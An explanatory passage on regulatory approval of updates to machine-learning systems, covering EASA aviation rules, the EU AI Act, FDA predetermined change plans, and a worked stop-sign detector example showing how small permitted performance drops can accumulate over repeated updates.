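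Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA requires an impact analysis if the aircraft computer that runs a model changes, even if the model itself does not, and that the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

If every update needs a new approval, operators have a reason to keep old versions. British police will have used the old face-search algorithm for nearly three years after the Home Office received evidence of its bias, even though the supplier had newer versions. No approval rule caused this delay, but slow approvals could cause similar ones. The AI Act also gives operators a reason to delay major changes. As passed in 2024, it mostly exempts high-risk systems already in use until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

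A change plan agreed in advance can reduce the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, published guidance on such plans in December 2024. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible risks. If the regulator accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn. Aviation is stricter for now. Halldale quotes EASA as ruling out learning in service and requiring a controlled, documented process for each update.

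A plan for the stop-sign detector might let the developer retrain it on new pictures from the same roads. The new version would have to score at least 0.90 in every listed kind of weather, on pictures the developer had not used before. If the car's monitoring then found too many missed signs, the operator would have to return to the previous version. Using a different camera or operating in a new country would require a new approval.

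Suppose such a plan allows the share of signs detected to fall by up to half a percentage point with each update. After ten updates, a detector that started at 99 percent could be down to 94 percent, although every update met the rule. The plan should therefore require that each version be compared with the one the regulator originally approved. It should also require fresh test data each time.

Change plans work best for small, predictable improvements. An update may give a general-purpose language model abilities that neither its maker nor the regulator foresaw, and tests written for the old version may not cover them. The maker then needs a new safety case, because the old list of hazards may be incomplete.
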